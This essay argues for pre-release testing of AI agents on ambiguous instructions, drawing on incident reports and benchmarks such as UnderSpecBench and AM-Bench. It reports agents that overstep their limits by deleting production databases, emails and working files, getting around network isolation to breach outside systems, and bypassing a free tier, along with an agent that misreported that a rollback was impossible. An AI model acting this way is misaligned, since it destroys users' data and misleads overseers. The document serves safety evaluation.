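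Smaller cases are just as mixed. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a developer who told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 pointers to the original files, and the agent followed them during cleanup and deleted 48,218 working files. Wang and colleagues list a case in which a user told the assistant OpenClaw only to suggest which emails to delete. OpenClaw lost that instruction when it condensed its working context, then deleted more than 200 emails. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of publicly reported incidents, a user asked an agent to create a demo account with realistic data. The agent wrote a paid subscription directly into the production database to get around the free tier's limits, although nobody had asked for an upgrade.

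Two companies also disclosed unauthorised access during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It attributes them to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on.

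Unclear instructions contributed to Anthropic's incidents. The prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access and did not specify which systems were in scope. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the limits in every prompt and phrase them as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

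| Incident | Was the instruction unclear? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, 2026 | Partly | The instruction did not enforce the limit to staging, but standing rules discouraged destructive commands |
| Replit, 2025 | No | The user had banned changes without permission |
| Claude Code file deletion, 2026 | No | The user had protected the originals, and the agent misread the folders |
| OpenClaw emails | Not at first | The agent lost a clear limit during the work |
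| Demo account | Yes | The user gave a goal but did not say which means were acceptable |
| OpenAI's tests, 2026 | Mostly no | The models circumvented technical controls |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Partly | The prompts left out the scope and misdescribed the environment |

Only the demo account is a clear example of an unclear instruction, and little damage seems to have resulted. Advocates of a gate should therefore be careful about citing the famous database deletions as proof that one is needed. To prevent such deletions, a developer would have to test how a model handles clear prohibitions and hidden hazards as well as vague requests.

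### Whether the damage is irreversible

Both famous deletions turned out to be reversible. The blogger Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin got his data back through a rollback the agent had told him was impossible. Abdelwahab, an employee of PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway recovered the database. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

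The recovery came too late to prevent all the harm. For more than 30 hours Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup. Its customers had no record of the people arriving on a Saturday to collect cars. PocketOS had to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Disclosing data can be much harder to reverse than deleting it. Wang and colleagues count 72 incidents that harmed real users, of which 32 involved data loss and ten involved data disclosure. In their wider catalogue, coding agents pushed internal screenshots to public repositories, and removing a screenshot does not remove copies other people have made. However, Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of the episodes in their study took extra effort from developers and reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage to a system.

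### What a capability test would detect

Deleting PocketOS's volume took a single short command. Any model that can work as a coding agent can send such a command, so a threshold for cyberattack or weapons ability cannot separate careful agents from careless ones. Crane's agent ran on what was then Anthropic's flagship model, which had been through the company's release process.

Capability tests also tend to assume a malicious user, but most of these accidents didn't involve one. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 confirmed safety failures reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found that the most consequential ones arose during ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of their 72 cases of real harm. By contrast, of the 89 attacks researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, 88 involved an adversary.

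The cybersecurity tests are an exception. A model without advanced hacking skills could not have broken into the systems that OpenAI's models reached, so thresholds for cyber ability help there. Capability thresholds mainly miss harm in everyday work, where an agent can do damage without any unusual ability.

### Why incident lists cannot give a rate

Incident lists can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they contain an unknown fraction of the failures and don't record how many tasks went well. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may be making mistakes more often, but the rise could also come from more people using them or more journalists writing about them.

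The reports are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records and found that two others conflicted with their sources. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware covered a claim that an agent had erased a finished season of a Swedish competition show (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). The broadcaster investigated and blamed "the human factor".

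Totals also depend on what counts as an incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records and separates realised harm from demonstrated capability. It classes the Replit deletion as realised harm. It classes an email that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data as only a demonstration, because nobody documented harm to a customer. A total that combined the two categories would partly depend on how much work security researchers had done.

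The lists also do not reliably record whether the instruction was clear. Wang and colleagues count 72 cases of real harm. The most common cause is "wrong target", with 23 cases, but they apply that label whether or not the task was unclear. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the deletion to misinterpreting a routine task, but in Crane's account, the agent's error was to take a drastic step that was not part of the task.

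The harm rates in the replications don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately placed a hazard where the agent would encounter it. Incidents are more useful as a source of realistic test cases than as a measure of that failure rate.

### Greater capability as a cure

Even if thresholds miss these accidents, a new gate may be unnecessary because better models will stop causing them. Wang and colleagues found 23 replications in which older or weaker models caused the reported harm but their five main models did not, including one based on a mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. On 63 of the tests, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the five main models. Tang and colleagues found that the overall rate of breakdowns between developers and agents fell over time.

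The improvement has been uneven, however. Violations of developers' explicit limits and agents' false reports about their own work each made up a growing share of the remaining breakdowns. In the replications, differences between the five models explained only 2% of the variation in harm, while differences between the test situations explained 75%. This suggests that switching between these models would not reduce harm much, though it is weaker evidence about a model far better than all five.

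A more capable agent will probably be better at finding the message that identifies the right database. If nobody wrote such a message, the agent has to recognise that it doesn't know and ask. That skill may also improve with capability, in which case the best models would easily pass a reliability gate and the gate would delay few releases. If the skill doesn't improve, the gate would reveal this before customers found out.

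### Overlap with alignment assessments

Developers already check whether their models behave recklessly or destructively, so a separate gate could duplicate their work. Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in its reports on earlier models. But its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within its scope.

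Anthropic has since built such a test. Its Mythos 5 model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic says uncertainty about the test's design makes it hard to know how concerning the 30% figure is. With a pass mark, the company would have to decide beforehand what rate it could accept, and design a test it trusted enough to apply that limit.

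A reliability gate would have the same blind spot, though, because testers who had not thought of a misconfigured exercise would have left it out of a reliability test too. The objection is also right that developers don't need a separate process. They could add underspecified instructions to their existing alignment assessments, as long as a bad enough result would block or restrict the release.

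### The size of the harm

Most of these accidents are far too small for a policy about catastrophe. Losing car bookings badly disrupted PocketOS for a weekend, but it got its data back, and a committee that has to consider biological weapons should not spend its time on incidents of that size. This is a good reason to keep the gate out of frameworks for catastrophic risk. A developer could still put it in its ordinary rules for launching products, where OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches over poor behaviour would have fit naturally.

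Small accidents can also add up, because thousands of companies may use the same model and different models often make the same mistake. All five models caused harm in the same 18 of the 108 replications that Wang and colleagues built. The people harmed may have had no say in the model's use, like the car-rental customers whose bookings disappeared.

A more serious difficulty is that easier remedies exist outside the model. Railway's 48-hour delay protects its users from both careless agents and careless people. When Wang and colleagues required a simulated user to confirm actions, none of the five models caused harm in any of its 27 runs. But GPT-5.6-luna completed the task in only 7 of its runs (26%), compared with 40% of runs without a defence. Real users, unlike the simulated one, may also approve a harmful action out of habit.

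These results favour the weaker form of the gate. If delays and confirmations can contain an unreliable agent, requiring them makes more sense than withholding the agent. But a developer that sells only the model can't always ensure that its customers use these safeguards, so the case for testing the model itself is stronger for such developers.

### Reliability as a help to attackers

A more dependable model could be more dangerous if misused. Suppose a cyberattack has twenty steps and fails if any one of them fails. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time, independently, completes the attack 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the attack 82% of the time. A gate that rewarded developers for making agents finish more tasks would therefore help attackers as well as customers.

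The danger comes from dependable task completion, whereas a gate for reliability under ambiguity mainly tests whether an agent dependably shows restraint by staying within the user's limits. Ji and colleagues call capability and restraint "separate competencies", and argue that training agents to complete tasks encourages them to act when they shouldn't. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 66% of 6,560 runs completed the task but also met a preset criterion for unsafe behaviour. Anthropic similarly warns that cybersecurity tests favour persistence and creativity in working around obstacles.

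An agent's restraint is of little use to an attacker. Someone planning a break-in can name the target, authorise every step and answer the agent's questions, so an agent that asks first mostly just takes longer. However, an agent that is good at interpreting an engineer's vague instructions will also be good at interpreting an attacker's. Testers can limit this side effect by scoring restraint separately and requiring only enough task completion to rule out an agent that never acts. Passing would not exempt a model from the dangerous-capability thresholds, so one that became more useful to attackers would still need the safeguards they require.

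## Testing agents on underspecified instructions

An agent that deletes the wrong staging database may have guessed which one the engineer meant, or it may make the same mistake even when told which one to delete. To distinguish these causes, testers need to see how the same agent performs with a clear instruction, keeping the task and environment fixed and varying only the information it receives.

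### Matched test cases

tairc recommends writing three versions of each case: an ambiguous one, a resolved one that fills the gap, and a clear control that gives the agent no reason to ask. Agents need a fourth version, because they can often look up a missing fact instead of asking for it. For the staging request, the set might look like this:

| Version | What the agent receives | Right response | Mistake it reveals |
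|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | The request, with two databases that fit it | Ask which one | Guessing |
| Findable | The same, plus a team note that identifies the old database | Read the note, then delete | Guessing, or asking without looking |
| Resolved | The request, then the engineer's answer to a question | Delete the database the engineer named | Ignoring the answer |
| Clear control | A request that gives the database's full name | Delete it | Asking a needless question |

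If testers used only the ambiguous version, an agent could get a perfect score by questioning every instruction. Testers use the clear control to count needless questions, and the resolved version to detect when an agent asks a good question but acts on its original assumption anyway.

Matched cases can also account for lucky guesses. Suppose the testers run two copies of the ambiguous case that are identical except for which database the imaginary engineer has in mind. The agent cannot tell the copies apart without asking, so any rule for guessing will be right half the time on average, while an agent that asks can get both right.

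Removing a detail from an instruction doesn't always deprive an agent of information it needs. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) created underspecified tasks by deleting parts of complete instructions, then ran agents on each task several times to see the effect. Agents always failed on some tasks, had mixed results on others, and reliably worked out the missing detail on the rest. Some deletions had simply created a different task. If a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 loses its age range, it becomes a request to find all users, and an agent that returns everyone has followed the instruction correctly. *LHAW* excluded 18 of 233 candidates from one workplace benchmark for this reason.

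### When an agent should ask

The right response to an ambiguous instruction depends on the loss a mistake would cause. Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the loss from a wrong guess and c the loss from asking. If an answer would resolve the ambiguity, the expected loss is pL from guessing and c from asking, so the agent should ask when pL is greater than c.

If the engineer needs two minutes to answer a question and the agent has a 10% chance of guessing wrong, the agent should ask when a wrong guess would lose more than 20 minutes. For a deletion that could lose 10,000 minutes of work, guessing has an expected loss of 1,000 minutes, so the agent should ask. It should go ahead if the engineer could undo the mistake in five minutes, because the expected loss is then half a minute.

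The same calculation also determines how confident an agent must be before it acts without asking. Even a 0.02% chance of error justifies asking when a mistake would lose 10,000 minutes, but the chance must exceed 40% when it would lose only five.

Some questions are not worth asking even when the stakes are high, because the answer would not help. If the chance of error after the answer is q, the agent should ask only when (p − q)L is greater than c. Asking "Could you provide more detail?" may leave q almost as high as p. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help the agent choose, whereas asking when the user must arrive might. The paper traces this distinction between information and its value for a decision to Ronald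 Howard's 1966 work.

The time lost by asking varies too. An agent working overnight might wait eight hours for a reply. If it could do nothing else in the meantime and the delay mattered, c would be 480 minutes, and a 10% chance of error would justify asking only if a mistake would lose more than 4,800 minutes. A sensible agent would lose less time by first doing the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer.

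Testers need only rough values for these quantities. When two databases fit the request equally well, p is about 50%, so a two-minute question is worthwhile whenever a mistake would be worse than losing four minutes. Losing a live database is far worse than that by any estimate. Testers can leave out close cases, where reasonable people would disagree about whether to ask, because they make poor test items for a gate. L should include everyone's losses, including those of customers who had no part in the conversation.

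### Scoring needless questions

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) made half the tasks in two test sets underspecified and scored the agents' decisions to ask for clarification using recall, precision and F1. Recall is the share of underspecified tasks on which the agent asked. Precision is the share of underspecified tasks among those on which the agent asked. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

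A gate should set separate minimums for recall and precision, because agents with opposite faults can have the same F1. If half the tasks are underspecified, an agent that asks on every task has 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 67%. An agent that never asks needlessly but misses half the gaps has 50% recall, 100% precision and the same F1. The first agent would annoy its users with needless questions, while the second would act on guesses and could do serious damage, such as deleting a database.

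*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored individual clarifying questions on 419 underspecified programming tasks and 80 fully specified ones. With a simple prompt, GPT-5.5 asked far too few questions. About 59% of them addressed a point on the benchmark's list of things to clarify, but they covered only 15% of the list. The researchers' method raised coverage to 37%, and 50% of its questions addressed a listed point. For each possible question, the method writes programs based on two plausible answers, runs them on the same inputs and drops the question if it finds no stable difference in their behaviour. Testers could use a similar check on their own cases, since an agent has no reason to ask when every reasonable reading of an instruction leads to the same result.

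### Violations when the target is unclear

UnderSpecBench, which Ji and colleagues released in July 2026, applies the matched design to software operations. It has 69 task families, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, and the researchers grounded each one in a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. Within a family, the environment, the tools and the correct action stay the same while the wording varies in three ways:

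- how clearly it states the intended action (four levels);
- how precisely it identifies the target (four levels);
- whether a mistake would stay contained or reach a shared or production system (two levels).

This gives 32 wordings for each family and 2,208 prompts in all. The agents ran without any human confirmation of their actions.

A program compares the system's state before and after each run. It records a safe success if the agent carried out the intended action on the right target and did nothing else wrong. It records wrong-target and over-scope errors separately, and a run with either counts as a boundary violation. If the agent took no action, a language model classifies its final message as a question, a refusal or a deferral, such as a plan or dry run. The model agreed with a human reviewer on 85 of 100 such messages. The scores for actions don't depend on a model's judgement,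 which would help if a developer disputed a failed result.

The paper's abstract says that 55.8–67.8% of runs violated a boundary, but this is the share of runs in which the agent acted. As a share of all runs, the rates are much lower:

| Harness and model | Agent acted (% of all runs) | Violations (% of runs with action) | Violations (% of all runs) | Agent asked (% of all runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
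| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 55.8 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 58.5 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 56.0 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 67.8 | 32.6 | 31.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 83.0 | 55.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 |

The choice of denominator changes which agent looks safest. DeepSeek-V4 ties for the lowest violation rate among runs in which the agent acted, but it has by far the highest rate among all runs because it acted so often. A gate should use all runs, since a user who gives a vague instruction bears the risk that the agent will act on it. The paper also reports an "under-completion" rate that should cover the runs in which the agent didn't act, but adding it to the other outcomes gives totals of 115% to 121%, so nobody should base a pass mark on it.

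The clarity of the target mattered most. When the instruction named a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes. When it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects, only 8.6% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes, and 75.1% hit a wrong target. Agents acted only somewhat less often when the target was least clear, in 59.5% of runs compared with 70.9% when it was clearest. Only about 5% of all runs with the least clear targets therefore ended in safe success.

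Vague wording about the action had a smaller effect. Among runs in which the agent acted, it reduced the safe success rate from 50.9% to 29.4%. If only one object fits, an agent can often work out what the user wants done to it.

The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would reach a shared or production system as when it would stay contained, even though L in the ask-or-act calculation was much higher. Refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs. The wording may have conveyed the danger too weakly, but an engineer who mentions a production system would expect the agent to recognize the danger.

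The number of questions an agent asked was a poor guide to its safety. Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, but it violated boundaries equally often in both and had fewer safe successes in Codex (15.5% of runs, compared with 25.3% in OpenCode). Asking helps only when the agent would otherwise have made a mistake.

The results also depended on the kind of system the agent was working on. Agents took over-scope actions in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as closing issues, but in 59.8% on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring. Changes to those systems can easily affect more than the object the user named. An overall average would hide these differences, so a developer should have to pass separately on each kind of work it wants to offer.

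These figures are more useful for designing a test than for judging how today's best agents behave. The benchmark used several small models, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The scoring also accepts only one action per task, so it may count a defensible alternative as a failure.

### Differences between models and harnesses

In October, *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of gaps. The researchers adapted 48 tasks, including audio transcription, directory permissions and sales reports, and wrote seven versions of each. One version is complete. In each of the other six, the goal, context or a constraint is either missing or ambiguous, and the staging request can have the same six problems. They ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four harnesses, for 20,160 runs.

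A run succeeds if it is both complete, meaning it produces the required result by the required steps, and compliant, meaning it breaks none of the task's rules. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask usually failed. The researchers estimated what would have happened with an answer by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the version with complete instructions.

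| Condition | Asked (%) | Completed (%) | Complied (%) | Success (%) | Estimated success with answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | – | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2 | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Missing goal | 31.8 | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7 | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Missing context | 15.6 | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
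| Ambiguous constraint | 5.8 | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Missing constraint | 4.9 | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

When the goal or context was unclear, most agents left the work unfinished but broke no rules. When the constraints were unclear, they finished about as often as they did with complete instructions, but broke the rules along the way. The second failure is more worrying for a deployment gate because a user who sees a finished job may not think to check how the agent did it.

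Agents were more likely to ask about a missing goal than an ambiguous one. So although they succeeded less often when the goal was missing, their estimated success with questions answered was higher for missing goals than for ambiguous ones. Pu and colleagues noticed a similar effect when they replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file". This could be harder for agents than deleting the details, because they made confident assumptions and didn't notice that anything was missing. A test made up only of instructions with obvious gaps would therefore be too easy.

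Success on complete instructions was a poor predictor of success on incomplete ones. Of the five models in AM-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best on complete instructions, succeeding about 84% and 82% of the time. Averaged across the six underspecified conditions, they came fourth and fifth, with 17% and 14%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came last on complete instructions but first when the goal was missing. Accounting for the estimated effect of answering the models' questions did not change their average order, so stopping to ask does not alone explain why the GPT models fell behind.

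The harness also mattered, and its effect depended on the model. Across the underspecified conditions, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 22.7% of runs in the Codex harness but only 4.9% in the NanoBot harness. But NanoBot with GLM-5.3 had the highest success rate of all 20 combinations, at 30.6%. A developer that tested its model only in its own harness would know little about how the model behaves in a customer's harness.

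Giving agents credit for asking questions can also change which harness looks best. Agents asked questions in 26.6% of underspecified runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three. NullClaw's observed success rate was 2.3 percentage points below Codex's, but its estimated success rate if questions had been answered was 6.4 points above. A gate that left questions unanswered and counted the unfinished work as failure would push developers towards harnesses that discourage asking.

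### Scoring agents on undisclosed rules

No run succeeded when the constraints were missing, but this is weak evidence against the agents because the researchers scored them on the rules in the complete instruction, which the agents had not seen. In one task, the agent must find times for a customer meeting. The complete version forbids it to open protected profiles and validation packets, and the descriptions of the relevant tools warn that they expose private data and credentials. The version with missing constraints drops both the ban and the warnings. It also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that opened the packet would be following its instructions.

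A developer whose agent failed a gate on such a task could fairly object that the agent could pass only by disregarding a suggestion in the request. By the standard Pu and colleagues used, the deletion may have created a new task in which the agent is allowed to open the packet.

A gate should score whether an agent respects unstated limits as well as the rules in the prompt. People leave most limits unstated, so a gate that ignored them would miss many of the mistakes it should prevent. An engineer who asks an agent to delete an old staging database doesn't add that it must leave a colleague's database alone. In the PocketOS incident, the agent used an access token from an unrelated file to delete the company's data. A contractor who did the same could not excuse it by saying that nobody had mentioned the token.

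A fair compromise is to score an agent on an unstated limit only if it could reasonably have recognised that limit. An ownership label or a team policy the agent could access would count. So would a widely shared professional norm, such as not borrowing someone else's credentials, or a visible gap that would make a careful person ask. The meeting task has none of these, since the tools' names and descriptions give little sign that the material is off limits.

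Testers can check this by giving the same request and tools to several experienced people who don't know the hidden rule. If most of them would open the packet too, the task should not count towards a pass mark. This takes expert time, and if the experts disagree about what is normal in their field, that is a good reason to leave the task out.

The AM-Bench version with ambiguous constraints is closer to a fair test. In the meeting task, the instructions forbid the agent to retrieve "clearly credential-bearing or secret material" but describe the packet as something used to complete the submission. Some agents don't retrieve the packet, and compliance across all tasks is 46.6%. But an agent might discover that the packet contains credentials only after opening it. A better test would put a warning where a careful agent would see it before opening the packet.

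How often agents asked fits this explanation. An agent can't ask about a rule if nothing suggests that the rule exists, and agents asked in only 4.9% of runs when a constraint was missing, compared with 31.8% when the goal was. In UnderSpecBench, agents also asked more often as the target became less clear, because they could see several candidates and ask which one the user meant.

### What answered questions recover

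The AM-Bench estimates assume that an answer restores everything the agent needs, and they don't count any rule the agent broke before asking. Pu and colleagues had tested real exchanges in February by giving agents a tool for asking questions and a simulated user to answer them. The simulated user is a language model that has the original instruction. It answers only questions about the deleted details and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement.

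Across the five models tested, asking questions recovered between 43% and 67% of the performance lost to the deletions. The test used 100 tasks whose original versions Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could solve, drawn from the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas. After the deletions, Opus solved 47% of the tasks without questions and 78% with them, while GPT-5.2 went from 42% to 74%. A task counted as solved if any of three runs succeeded, so the scores would be lower under a stricter measure such as pass^k, which requires every run to succeed.

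The benefit of asking questions varied by task. On tasks from a simulated software company, questions added only four to seven percentage points, although GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of its runs. On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had already solved 79% of them without help, asked in just 11% of runs and gained nothing.

Some agents also got the same benefit while asking less often. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of runs and Sonnet in 73%. A language model reviewing the exchanges judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for more than it needed in 38% of the runs where it asked anything.

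Agents can adjust how often they ask questions when the prompt makes clear how willing the user is to be interrupted. In one version, the researchers told Sonnet that the user was waiting in a live session to answer. In another, they told it that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Over 300 runs, Sonnet asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. The answers raised its partial-credit score by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive.

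In UnderSpecBench, by contrast, agents hardly responded to how serious a mistake would be. The difference may lie in the prompts, since Pu and colleagues told the agent outright when to ask, while UnderSpecBench's prompts only hinted at the danger. If so, a developer might pass a gate by adding a sentence to the agent's standing instructions. That would be a legitimate improvement as long as the sentence also went into the product, and the pass should apply only to versions that include it.

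### Training agents to ask

Developers can also train models to ask better questions. CLEAT estimates how much each question helps the model being trained. It runs the model repeatedly from the same point in a simulated task, letting the model continue in some runs and making it ask a particular question in others. The question's value is the difference between the average results, which include any penalty the benchmark applies for asking. CLEAT uses these comparisons to train both the model and a small controller that decides when to ask. It keeps updating the estimates because a question loses value if the model learns to do equally well without it.

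Before training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, correctly chose whether to ask a question or proceed 65.7% of the time on a mix of clear and unclear instructions. After training, it did so 84.0% of the time. Its success rate on simulated airline customer-service tasks also rose, from 23.8% to 35.0%. But on another benchmark of requests with missing information, the trained model resolved every necessary point in only 35% of cases. All the users were simulated, so it is unclear how well the method would work with people who answer vaguely or change their minds.

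Training can improve an agent's results while reducing the number of questions it asks. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a separate small model to an agent to ask its questions. Adding the untrained model lowered the success rate slightly, from 15.4% to 14.9%, with an average of 4.2 questions per task. After training, the model asked 1.3 questions per task and the success rate rose to 17.8%. These gains suggest that developers could work towards meeting a demanding gate, though the success rates are still low.

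An agent that does well on a test with equal numbers of clear and ambiguous queries can still ask many needless questions in ordinary use. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model that answers questions about financial tables. It asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous queries and 26.0% of clear ones. If half of all queries were ambiguous, about 23% of its requests for clarification would be needless. Only about 16% of queries in their dataset are ambiguous, and at that rate 61% of its requests would be needless. A gate should therefore report separately how often an agent asks for clarification on clear instructions, and set the limit for that rate according to how common unclear instructions are in the agent's intended work.

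## Testing whether behaviour repeats across runs and rewordings

Given the same request and the same databases, an agent may ask on Monday which staging database to delete, then guess on Tuesday. A test that runs each case once could easily miss the guess. Repeating each case and averaging the results reduces the role of luck, but an average can still hide how often users would encounter failures.

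### What pass^k adds to an average

Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of their runs. The steady agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task. Pass^8 measures the share of tasks an agent completes in all of eight runs. The steady agent scores 90%, and the erratic agent scores 0.9⁸, or about 43%, if its runs are independent. An owner can find the task the steady agent fails and stop using the agent for it, but the erratic agent could fail on any task.

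*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task, to test customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, the agent has to follow a written company policy, and a program compares the final state of the database with the intended one. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs on the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, independent runs would have given a pass^8 of about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been reliable on some tasks and much worse on others.

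Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for a task with c successes in n runs as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes, and then average it across tasks. Nine successes in ten runs give 9/45, or 20%, for k = 8. Raising the measured 90% success rate to the eighth power would give 43%, but this overstates pass^k on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the eighth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

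Researchers still use the measure. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, uses it to score task success. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, also divides pass^3 by the average success rate to separate repeatability from ability. An agent with a 60% success rate and a pass^3 of 45% would score 0.75. This ratio would be a poor pass mark because an agent that always solves one task in ten and always fails the other nine gets the top score of 1.

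Repeated runs of an ordinary benchmark do not test reliability under ambiguity. Yao and colleagues, for example, rewrote their customers' instructions until each allowed only one outcome. For a gate, testers would have to apply pass^k to ambiguous cases, such as the two staging databases, and count a run as a success only if the agent stayed within the engineer's goal and limits. AM-Bench ran each underspecified task three times, which is enough to calculate pass^3 but not pass^8.

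### Twelve measures of reliability

The most detailed study of how agents' behaviour varies is by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, who tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

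The researchers ran each task five times with identical instructions and also wrote five paraphrases of it. In other runs, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout, or changed the data format and the tools' parameter names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the record of the run for broken rules.

| Group | Measure | What it captures |
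|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same types of action |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same sequence |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Success with tool faults, relative to normal success |
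| Robustness | Environment | Success with changed formats and tool interfaces, relative to normal success |
| Robustness | Prompt | Success with paraphrased instructions, relative to normal success |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
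| Predictability | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no broken rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

All twelve run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

### Why consistency cannot be the pass mark

Outcome consistency is the average across tasks of (2p − 1)², with p again the share of runs that succeed. With five runs per task, only three scores are possible:

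| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

Success in four runs out of five gives p = 0.8, so the consistency score is 0.6², or 0.36. Improving an agent from no successes to four would therefore lower its score by almost two thirds.

A real model can score well on consistency and robustness while failing most of its runs. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, part of the study's public dashboard, reports that this early model succeeded in only 20.5% of runs on the airline tasks but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency, mostly because it repeatedly failed the same tasks. It also scored 0.98 for robustness, which compares an agent's success under changed conditions with its normal success. When an agent rarely succeeds under normal conditions, its success rate has little room to fall.

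Using only a few runs also makes erratic agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but in a five-run test it will score 0.2 on average, because chance sometimes produces four or five matching results.

Measuring consistency is still useful alongside measuring success. Rabanser and colleagues point out that two agents can have the same accuracy even if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. Developers can debug or block tasks that fail every time. If an agent always misreads "old" as "created first", its harness could require confirmation for any deletion that depends on age, but no such rule would help if the agent chose a meaning at random.

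### What the study found

Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, where an agent has many more ways to go wrong. The newest models in the study are now several releases old, so current ones may do better.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

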